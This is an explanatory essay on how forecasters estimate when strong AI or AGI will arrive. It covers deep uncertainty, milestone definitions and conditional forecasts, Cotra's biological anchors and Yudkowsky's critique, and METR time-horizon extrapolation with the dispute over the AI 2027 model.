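# Forecasting when strong AI will arrive without a reliable model or cheap evidence

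## What it means to forecast AI without a working method

AI timeline forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach some very high level of ability. Most often that level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across nearly all cognitive work. Researchers have been asking experts for dates since at least 1973, and governments, companies and individuals now make plans that depend on the answer, though no one has shown that any method of predicting these dates works.

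No tested theory gives a date for the first strong AI, and there are no earlier cases to count. Astronomers, by contrast, can date a solar eclipse centuries ahead because they know the laws that govern the orbits of the earth and moon, and observers have confirmed those laws many times. Elections follow no such law, but there have been so many that analysts can compare old polls with the results to see how far off the polls tend to be.

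Luke Muehlhauser made the comparison with eclipses in *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a more general account in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They wrote that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by induction from past cases, as a car insurer does, or by deduction from a theory. Failing both, the forecaster can only offer personal judgement. Their subject is the probability of human extinction from AI, which is harder to forecast than a date, but their example of asteroid strikes is useful here. Nobody has observed a strike large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists can estimate the odds of one because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls as size rises. People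 can therefore sometimes forecast an unprecedented event if something well understood connects it to common events, but nobody has established such a connection for strong AI.

### No good model and no cheap evidence

"No good model" here means that nobody has checked a method for dating strong AI against the outcomes of similar past events. Models do exist, and the recent history of a detailed one maintained by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shows why the missing checks matter. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's own help accounted for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive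 version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. Events with a 4% chance do happen. If the model had made fifty earlier predictions of this kind, anyone could judge from their outcomes whether this was bad luck or a bad model, but it has no such record.

The nearest thing to a successful forecast comes from chess. In 1989 David Levy asked 43 participants in the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would defeat the human champion. As Muehlhauser recounts, one named the right year, 1997, while 28 guessed later years and one said never. In 1990 Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the improvement in chess programs and got the date almost exactly right. But chess programs had been improving steadily for two decades on a measure from which forecasters could also tell what counted as winning. Muehlhauser concluded that a forecaster of strong AI would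 need a measure on which progress is regular enough to extrapolate and a known level robustly implies that strong AI has arrived, but in 2013 he knew of none.

Forecasters have a discouraging record on AI questions that resolve within a year or two. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions and found that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but still expected too little. Automated forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, yet in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems,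 a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year, and AI did solve one. Some specialists reply that all these misses are correlated and should count as roughly one mistake. They may be right, but then the record contains far fewer independent tests than it appears to. Forecasts decades ahead have hardly any record, since few researchers want to wait that long for a result.

"No cheap evidence" means that the evidence that would settle the date is hard to obtain, hidden from most forecasters, or still in the future. Benchmark scores and company revenues are easy to obtain, but they leave a wide range of dates open. METR's assessment of Anthropic took more work, drawing on about 11 weeks of internal company data and on staff interviews, as reported in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026). METR disclosed that Anthropic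 had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it could help others go faster. Even for the evaluators, much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible readings, and they would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace.

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they cannot. "Deep uncertainty" is a later and somewhat wider term for situations in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the right probabilities. A car insurer deals with risk, because it can check its probabilities against past claims. Forecasters of strong AI have no such record, so they face deep uncertainty even when they express their judgement as a probability.

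### What a timeline contains

Such judgements are still worth stating carefully. Careful forecasters use "timeline" to mean a probability distribution over the date at which a stated milestone is reached. For every year *t*, it gives the probability *F*(*t*) that the milestone has been reached by then. The median is the date at which *F* reaches 50%, and the mode is the most likely year. The 80% interval runs from the date where *F* reaches 10% to the date where it reaches 90%.

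The mode and the median are the same on a symmetrical curve. Timeline forecasts are almost never symmetrical, because the event cannot arrive earlier than today but delays can add up for decades, so the curve has a steep left side and a long right tail. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord discusses a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project published early that year for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mode was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Kokotajlo has since moved to much earlier dates, so only the shape of the forecast matters here.

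Someone who hears only the mode will expect strong AI in two years, but the median is four years and the 80% interval runs from one year to about twenty-five. Ord also divides the same distribution by American presidential term: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and many readers took the year for a prediction. That November the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year (the mode) at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. The mean would have been no better a summary, because it is infinite if a forecaster gives even a small probability to "never". The median stays finite as long as "never" gets less than half.

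### Choosing the event

A forecaster first has to choose which event a probability distribution will cover. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi lists some of the things people mean when they talk about timelines. These events, which could be years apart, include the development of a system with given capabilities, a visible effect on the physical world, the moment when AI has taken over AI research, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

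Three milestones come up often enough to compare in detail. The AI Futures Project has long forecast what it calls the Automated Coder. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports its panel's answers to a question about AGI, given in April and May of that year. Ord forecasts transformative AI, which he defines by its power over the world.

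| Milestone | What has to be true | How anyone would know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated Coder (AI Futures Project) | The leading AI company would sooner lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding | Someone judges a choice that the company never actually has to make |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | A commercially available system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | More than half of the panel agrees that it exists |
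| Transformative AI (Ord) | AI could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | No agreed test |

The Automated Coder concerns one kind of work, and a company could build one without outsiders noticing. The expert panel's AGI has to be on sale, so a laboratory that kept such a system for its own use would not have reached the milestone. Nor would a laboratory whose system cost six times as much as the people it outperformed. Ord's definition does not mention price or availability, and a system could meet it while remaining poor at some occupations, so either Ord's milestone or the panel's could come first. Ord's median is 2038 and the panel's is 2050. The gap must come partly from real disagreement about the pace of progress and partly from the definitions, but no one can tell from the published figures how much comes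 from each.

The same forecaster may also switch milestones. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues put most of their effort into forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The Automated Coder is a different milestone, so comparing the headline dates for the two tells a reader little about how the group's views have changed.

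### Forecasts with a condition attached

The panel's median of 2050 also has a condition in it. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100, and then, supposing that it does, a 25% chance of this by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. To remove the supposition, multiply by 0.8. The chances become 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and the overall 50% point moves to about 2057 if one draws a straight line between the last two. (This is rough, because the inputs are medians of many people's answers and not one person's distribution.)

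Many forecasts also depend on an assumption about how fast people choose to develop AI. In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project decided that its forecasts would describe development going as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, its supplementary notes implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention, but some members were not allowing for them. Accordingly, when Lifland and colleagues say that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, they assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Older surveys made similar assumptions. Muehlhauser describes a 2011 survey that asked 35 conference participants to give dates assuming that no global catastrophe halts progress.

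To get from such a forecast to one about what will actually happen, a forecaster needs two more numbers:

P(by *t*) = P(no slowdown) × P(by *t*, given no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(by *t*, given a slowdown)

Suppose, with invented figures, that strong AI has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and that a slowdown has a 30% chance. The overall chance of arrival is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45. Allowing for a slowdown moves the forecast from 60% to below even odds, with no change of view about the technology. A slowdown is a real possibility, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September 2026 to improve its models more slowly.

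A conditional forecast can also mislead when the condition is itself evidence about the outcome. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of asking whether the American economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. A bad economy might be the reason they win, so the answer is little guide to what their victory would cause. A forecast that assumes no slowdown in AI development has the same problem. People are most likely to slow development when strong AI looks close, so the futures without a slowdown will include a disproportionate number in which it never looked close. "As fast as is technically feasible" is better wording because the forecaster then has to imagine removing any slowdown.

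### Milestones with blurred edges

Ord admits that his own milestone is vague, and defends it with an analogy. Hikers in a valley see a mountain rising through a cloud, and they talk about being inside the cloud and then above it. As they climb, the mist thickens so gradually that no one can say when they entered. The words were still useful in the valley, because they helped the hikers decide to pack ropes for the poor visibility and cameras for the view from the top. Ord thinks the concept of AGI is likewise good for planning from a distance, but gets worse as people approach it. He adds that the concept is already becoming less clear, since a piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that existing systems qualify as AGI.

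The objection is that nobody can score a forecast of entering the mist, because people could dispute for years whether AI has become able to take over the world, and every forecaster could keep claiming to have been right. Forecasters improve by comparing their stated probabilities with outcomes, so a field that forecasts only vague events can never develop the tested method it lacks.

Ord answers that sharp definitions have their own problem. A forecast of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs depends heavily on the last few jobs, some of which people may reserve for humans for reasons of legal responsibility or personal relationships. Those details don't matter to someone who wants to know how long there is to prepare, and that person would need a second forecast linking the sharp event to the one that matters. This seems right for planning, but it doesn't solve the scoring problem.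 The obvious remedy is to forecast some sharp events alongside the vague one and to be open about the guesswork in linking them. The panel's majority vote is an ingenious compromise, but it turns a forecast about AI into a forecast of what a group of experts will say about it.

### From Muehlhauser to Ord

Estimates of when strong AI would arrive used to span a far larger range. Muehlhauser opened his 2013 essay with a 2009 conversation in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, expected self-improving AI within one to ten decades, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought a few thousand years was more reasonable. Muehlhauser distrusted the usual ways of deciding between such estimates because experts get no feedback on an event that has never occurred, and hardware trends leave out software. A social collapse could also delay AI, and a race like the one that followed Sputnik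 could speed it up. The best result he found for experts was the 1973 survey, in which the most common answer for human-level AI was "more than 50 years". That answer turned out to be correct, but it set no latest date for AI's arrival.

Muehlhauser settled on the rule that nobody should be 70% confident that AI is less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it is more than 100 years away. This means assigning at least a 30% chance to AI arriving after 2043 and at least a 30% chance to it arriving before 2113. The rule is loose, and Muehlhauser acknowledged that he had not explained his reasoning in detail, but it rules out being confident that AI is thousands of years away.

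Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2021 and attacked attempts to derive the year from computing power. In 2026, Ord accepted that the evidence cannot pin down a date but drew a different lesson from experts' disagreement. He argues that anyone who holds a narrow range must think it very unlikely that equally well-informed people who disagree are seeing things more clearly. The argument is weaker if those people make the same mistakes, as Todd's scores suggest many of them recently did. Still, Ord points out that timelines now considered long are often only ten or twenty years. His own 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years.

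## Estimating the date from computing power

In the oldest kind of model for dating strong AI, the forecaster estimates how much computing power strong AI needs, projects how much people will have in each future year, and picks the first year in which they will have enough. The approach is appealing because engineers can count the operations a computer performs, while nobody has a unit for intelligence. That count has also risen fairly smoothly for decades.

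### Moravec's crossing point

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the date this way in his book *Mind Children* (1988), as Yudkowsky (2021) recounts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Moravec began with the retina, whose computations scientists understood better than those of any other part of the brain, and scaled up to an estimate of 10¹³ operations per second for the whole brain. He then projected from the trend in supercomputer speeds that they would reach this figure by about 2010, and concluded that strong AI would arrive around then.

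This forecast was very accurate about hardware, since supercomputers reached the predicted speed in 2008, but strong AI did not follow. A bad estimate of the brain's computing power does not explain much of the failure, because such errors shift the date only a little when computing power grows a thousandfold each decade. In 2001 Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, two thousand times Moravec's figure, but at that growth rate computers would reach the higher figure only eleven years after the lower one. Moravec's larger omission was that he did not account for the work of finding a program that would make a computer as fast as a brain intelligent.

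### The biological anchors report

Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, included that cost in the calculation. She asked when an AI project could afford to train a "transformative model", a single model whose many copies would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She measured computation in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

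The calculation has two halves: how much training a transformative model would need with the methods of 2020, and when somebody could pay for it. For the first half, Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing one. That question has several reasonable answers, since one can count a single person's learning or the whole of evolution. She used six of them and called them anchors. The three that carry most of the weight rest on a formula:

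training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *N*

*F* is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra's central value was 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain. *H* is the effective horizon length, roughly how many subjective seconds of data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. *N* is the number of such horizons the model must process in training. It rises with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which Cotra expected to be about 3 × 10¹⁴.

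For a rough check, suppose the model needs one horizon of training per parameter. With a horizon of 30 seconds, the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 30 × 3 × 10¹⁴, or about 10³² FLOP. If it takes a full working day to find out whether a change helped, the horizon is about 30,000 seconds and training takes a thousand times as much computation. Cotra thought that anything from one second to several years was plausible, and called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

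The research group Epoch AI summarised the report in 2022 and gave these medians and weights:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training FLOP | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as one brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network with horizons of up to about 17 minutes | 10³² | 65% for the three horizons together |
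| Medium horizon | The same, with horizons from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | |
| Long horizon | The same, with horizons from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | All six anchors are much too low | | 10% |

Some of the inputs are odd. To get the evolution figure, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that each computed, on average, as much as a nematode worm. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight partly because it implied a good chance that systems no bigger than existing ones would already be transformative.

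The second half of the calculation multiplies three trends. Every two to three years, better algorithms halve the computation that a given task needs. The price of computation halves every two and a half years until it has fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run rises quickly until 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. After 2025, the three trends together increase effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms) about 2.5-fold a year.

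Combining the two halves gives a chance of about 8% that someone can afford a transformative model before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought her forecast was too high for the next few years, when regulation or a shortage of data might hold AI back, and too low for late in the century, when researchers would probably have found other routes. In January 2023 Epoch AI published a review of five models of AI timelines, and its staff placed half of their total trust in Cotra's. By then her own median had moved to 2040, partly because she had adopted a less demanding definition of "transformative".

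### Yudkowsky's three factors

Yudkowsky wrote his essay against Cotra's report, as an imagined dialogue that begins with Moravec in 1988, and he meant the argument to cover every model of this family. He accepts that people can predict strong AI *eventually*. The hardware available keeps rising, the hardware needed keeps falling as knowledge accumulates, and at some point the lines must cross. His argument is about naming the year:

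1. The date depends on the hardware available, on how much people know about building minds, and on how much hardware it takes to build one at each level of knowledge.
2. People can graph only the hardware available.
3. Ignorance of any one of the three is enough to ruin the date.

Even the most careful graph of hardware progress will not produce a date for strong AI. Yudkowsky compares Moravec to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He also proposes a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to work out when to worry, because nobody knows the current minimum.

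Nobody in this debate disputes premise 1, and Cotra's model has a term for each of the three factors. The anchors are her attempt to get around premise 2 by using the brain to estimate how much hardware a mind needs. Yudkowsky replies that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, yet no one infers that strong AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People see that this inference is silly because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks the comparison based on computation looks respectable only because people know much less about how brains and chips each use computation. One known difference is that a typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to use billions of cells in parallel to do what a fast chip might do in sequence with far less computation.

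Premise 3 is too strong, because it matters how ignorant the forecaster is. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a forecaster who gets the requirement wrong by a factor of a thousand gets the date wrong by three years, which plenty of people could plan around. But a forecaster who does not know whether the method works at any scale cannot give a useful date, and in 2021 Yudkowsky thought that people were in this position. He suspected that the exact design of GPT-3, enlarged to the size of a brain, would level off at about the ability he expected of GPT-4. The systems of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4. They are not a clean test of his claim, because they also use kinds of training that GPT-3 did not have, but they make it hard to believe that the whole approach was about to stall.

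### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper had made a related argument about history in general. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history. Since no one can predict by scientific means how knowledge will grow, he concluded, no one can predict the course of history that way either. The premise that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable is close to a truth of logic if it concerns the *content* of future knowledge, because someone who could write out next decade's discovery today would already have made it. If the date of strong AI depends on algorithms that nobody has thought of yet, Popper's argument seems to imply that no one can predict it scientifically.

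But predicting the rate of progress does not require knowing the discoveries behind it. Someone can forecast that algorithms will become three times as efficient every year without knowing what the improvements will be. Moravec did this with hardware. Over twenty years, chip engineers made many discoveries that he could not have described in 1988, yet he predicted their combined effect on the speed of supercomputers to within two years. Popper himself allowed predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. A forecast that efficiency will keep rising at some rate while research effort keeps growing seems to be a prediction of this kind.

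Popper's argument still has some force. A rate is reliable only while the process behind it stays the same, and a new discovery can change that process. Yudkowsky's remaining factor, the hardware needed for a mind at a given level of knowledge, is not a rate. It depends on the design of the first system that succeeds, and Popper said no one can know this sort of thing in advance. His argument therefore leaves room for forecasting how fast AI knowledge grows, but it counts against certainty about how much knowledge will be enough.

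### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy at the time, defended the method on different grounds in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the criticisms but still found the method useful. He argued that training one gigantic model with the methods of 2020 is an unusually wasteful way to get strong AI. If it would work at some price, people will probably have strong AI by the time they can afford it, through that method or a cheaper one. Any discovery that Cotra failed to foresee would bring the date forward. Read this way, the model gives a soft latest date, and not knowing what people will discover weakens a latest date much less than it weakens a best guess.

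He also answered the point about 20 watts. He would have wanted to see a forecast based on watts if AI systems had become steadily more capable as they drew more power, and had begun to match insects at about the power an insect uses. He thought something like this was true of computation.

Yudkowsky had objected that even an estimate of the latest date assumes that the wasteful method works. Karnofsky thought something close to it probably would work. Their main disagreement seems to be about deep learning, not about how to forecast. So far deep learning has done much better than Yudkowsky expected.

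Karnofsky's defence treats the model's result as a latest date, which gives no reason to doubt an early one. He accepted this, and wrote that the report should not change the mind of someone who expected AI soon for other reasons. Cotra's report nevertheless contained a full probability distribution, with only 8% before 2030, and she preferred to read it as a rough central estimate. Karnofsky's argument does not support taking the 8% as evidence that strong AI was at least a decade away.

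### What had gone wrong by 2026

Enough years have passed to check Cotra's growth terms, though not her date. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) checks them using Epoch AI's figures for actual growth, collected in a 2025 review by John Crox. Effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, with a factor of 3.6 from more computation in the largest training runs and a factor of 3 from better algorithms. Alexander says forecasters had assumed total growth of 3.6-fold a year, which coincidentally matches the actual growth from computation alone.

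Cotra's estimates of spending and chip prices were close. She did not account for the length of training runs, which companies increased, and this caused a small error. Her main error was underestimating algorithmic progress, which she put at about 1.3-fold a year when it was threefold.

The effect on the date is easy to work out. Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to strong AI as about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take the 10²³ FLOP of 2020 to about 10³⁵, near the medium-horizon anchor. The time needed is the number of orders of magnitude divided by the logarithm (base 10) of yearly growth:

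- at 3.6-fold growth, 12 ÷ 0.556 = 21.6 years
- at 10.7-fold growth, 12 ÷ 1.029 = 11.7 years

Counting from 2020, the first sum ends in the early 2040s and the second in the early 2030s. Correcting the algorithmic term alone gives 13.1 years, so that one input accounts for 8.5 of the 9.9 years between them. (The first sum falls a decade short of Cotra's own median because the trends she assumed after 2025 multiply to only about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate twelve orders of magnitude take 30 years. The 3.6 presumably includes the faster rise in spending that she expected before 2025.)

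Cotra had warned readers that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition systems dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match the oldest, AlexNet. The amount needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two or three years, reasonably arguing that researchers could not yet aim directly at transformative AI as they can at a benchmark.

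Most of the error came from the choice of task rather than from Cotra's caution. If she had used the 16-month figure unchanged, algorithmic efficiency would have grown about 1.7-fold a year, and the twelve orders of magnitude would have taken about 18 years instead of 21.6. Later research found that algorithmic progress can look ten times faster or slower depending on whether it is measured on an easy or a hard task, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra also capped progress. For the medium-horizon anchor, algorithms could improve at most a thousandfold by 2100. At threefold a year they would reach that cap in a little over six years, so anyone correcting the model has to raise the cap as well as the rate.

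Crox corrected the inputs to a successor model, which Tom Davidson built for Open Philanthropy in 2023 to study how quickly AI would go from automating a fifth of cognitive tasks to automating essentially all of them. In the model, AI can speed up its own development. According to Alexander, the model's median date for AGI was 2043, and Crox's corrections moved it to 2030. This makes the new growth figures seem to matter more than they did. Crox started from a date of about 2040 and found that faster growth alone brought full automation forward only to late 2034. The rest of the change came from his judgement that the AI of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which cut the computation required for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. He called this the more debatable of his two changes.

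This should encourage people who build such models. Cotra predicted that AI would improve mainly through more computation, and that the improvement would be smooth enough to measure. She was right, though many clever people disagreed. The strange anchors mattered very little. Alexander notes that the high and low ones roughly cancel, so keeping only the most plausible anchor gives almost the same date.

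Yudkowsky was also right about some things. The forecast failed because of the growth of knowledge, one of two factors he had said nobody could graph. He had also argued that if deep learning were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find something better before then, so AI would come sooner than Cotra's median either way. No such replacement has appeared, but he was right about the direction of the error, and people who took the model's uncertainty as a reason to relax should have taken it as a reason to worry. However, Epoch AI has since quantified algorithmic progress. Premise 2 was a fair description of 2020, when Cotra had six data points from one old task, but it was not a permanent limit on what people can know.

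It is too early to credit the repaired model with getting the date right. Alexander's evidence for 2030 is that it matches what well-informed people now expect, but those people have been watching the same trends. It was also possible to reach that year without the new data. Kokotajlo recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, changing each input to what he thought more realistic, and getting a median of about 2030. If the same spreadsheet gives 2030 or 2050 depending on who fills it in, people can use it to find out where they disagree but not who is right.

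### Three tests for a model

The history of these models suggests asking of any new one which input most affects its answer, whether anyone has measured that input, and whether the method would have worked if applied at earlier dates.

A forecaster can find the input that most affects the answer by varying each one in turn across a plausible range. In the calculation above, raising yearly growth from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold shortens the wait by almost ten years. The requirement would have to fall by a factor of about 300,000 to have the same effect. Cotra gave readers a spreadsheet they could adjust, but she entered growth rates as fixed values. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety group Apollo Research pointed out that this made the model overconfident, and Alexander thinks that a range for algorithmic progress would have exposed the weak point. The model gave less than a 10% chance of arrival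 by the dates that are now typical median forecasts. Guessing which input matters most is not a good enough substitute for testing each one. The blogger Nostalgebraist saw early on that the elaborate model depended on one or two numbers, but he focused his criticism on Moore's law, the long-running growth in chip performance, and mentioned algorithmic progress only briefly.

Hernandez and Brown measured algorithmic progress carefully, but on a task from which Cotra could learn little about the frontier. Horizon length, which is the amount of data that one useful piece of feedback takes during training, is a worse problem. An Epoch AI researcher tentatively concluded in *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* that forecasters cannot use it in practice to estimate training needs, because it is hard to measure and because developers can save computation, for example by ordering the training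 material from easy to hard. It is also easy to confuse with METR's "time horizon", the length of job that a finished AI can complete, and Alexander's discussion comes close to doing so. The computation that companies use is much easier to estimate. By Epoch AI's estimate, Grok-3, released by xAI in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about a thousand times as much as GPT-3 took less than five years earlier.

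Testing a method at earlier dates means giving it only the data that people had then. Moravec's method fails this test, since it gave 2010. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the character who stands for Open Philanthropy defends Cotra's method on the grounds that it would also have pointed to about 2050 in earlier years. That would be mildly reassuring, because a forecast that moves a year later every year is a bad sign, but a method can give the same wrong answer many times. A more useful test is to check what an old version of the model implied about years that have since passed. Cotra's implied a figure for effective compute, and by Alexander's numbers the real figure outgrew it by a factor of about three each year, or more than two hundred over five years. Forecasters could have noticed this well before 2026 if they had checked every year. Models built on measured AI performance are easier to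 check because new scores appear every few months.

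## Extending measured trends

Since 2025, the best-known forecasters of when strong AI will arrive have mostly started from what AI systems can already do. They take a measure of performance that has risen steadily and extend the trend to the level they think marks strong AI. This method doesn't require them to guess how much computing power a mind needs, but they still have to guess how the trend will continue and what level of performance counts as strong AI.

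### METR's time horizons

Most of them began with METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to finish as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

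P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to complete a task, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% probability of success.

People often misread a two-hour horizon as meaning that an AI can work unattended for two hours or has even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The people who were timed had no prior context for the tasks, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire. Computers can also check the answers to these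 tasks, which is not true of the work in most jobs.

Horizons have grown roughly exponentially. METR's first report in 2025 highlighted a doubling time of seven months, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four. If the trend holds, the forecast takes one line of arithmetic:

wait = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

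The formula's result is more sensitive to errors in the doubling time than to errors in the present horizon. Fortunately, the doubling time is the more reliable estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and for the small number of people who tried each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the times recorded for humans could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster pace.

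### The AI 2027 timelines model

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, came with a model that forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two methods extended METR's trend from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes to the horizon a superhuman coder would need. One forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, thought that was about a month and a half of human work, and another, Eli Lifland, thought it was ten years.

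They also had to choose a curve. They gave about 45% of the weight to one on which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve, *n* doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The total stays below 45 months however large *n* is, so the horizon becomes infinite less than four years after the start. The curve passes every finite target before then.

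titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, pointed this out in a long critique in June 2025. The consequence is that the starting data hardly matter:

| Present horizon | Target | Doublings needed | Wait if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Wait if each doubling is 10% shorter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months of work | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years of work | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
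| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years of work | 52 | 234 months | just under 45 months |

(These sums assume 2,000 working hours in a year. They leave out the help that AI gives to AI research, which the model added separately and which brings all the dates closer.)

An AI that could only do work that takes a human 15 nanoseconds would be useless, yet on the faster curve it is about eight months behind real AIs. When a Reddit user entered 15 nanoseconds into the full model, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026. The median moved to 2035 because more than half of the simulations used slower curves.

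So the 10% figure largely determined the early dates, but nobody had measured it, and the forecasters had entered it without a range of uncertainty. METR's data could not determine its value either. titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to the data, each with three adjustable numbers, and found that they fitted almost equally well. Yet by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

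titotal had other complaints. Run backwards, the model implied that AI's help had made AI research about two thirds faster since 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate was 3% to 30%. The write-up of the more elaborate method showed a curve fitted to benchmark scores, but the simulations used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgement. And a widely shared graph, which Scott Alexander presented as AI 2027's prediction, did not come from the model at all.

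### The authors' reply

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025) conceded several mistakes but defended the curve. They paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Correcting the problems the two had found, along with a few the team had noticed, moved the median date for a superhuman coder under Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

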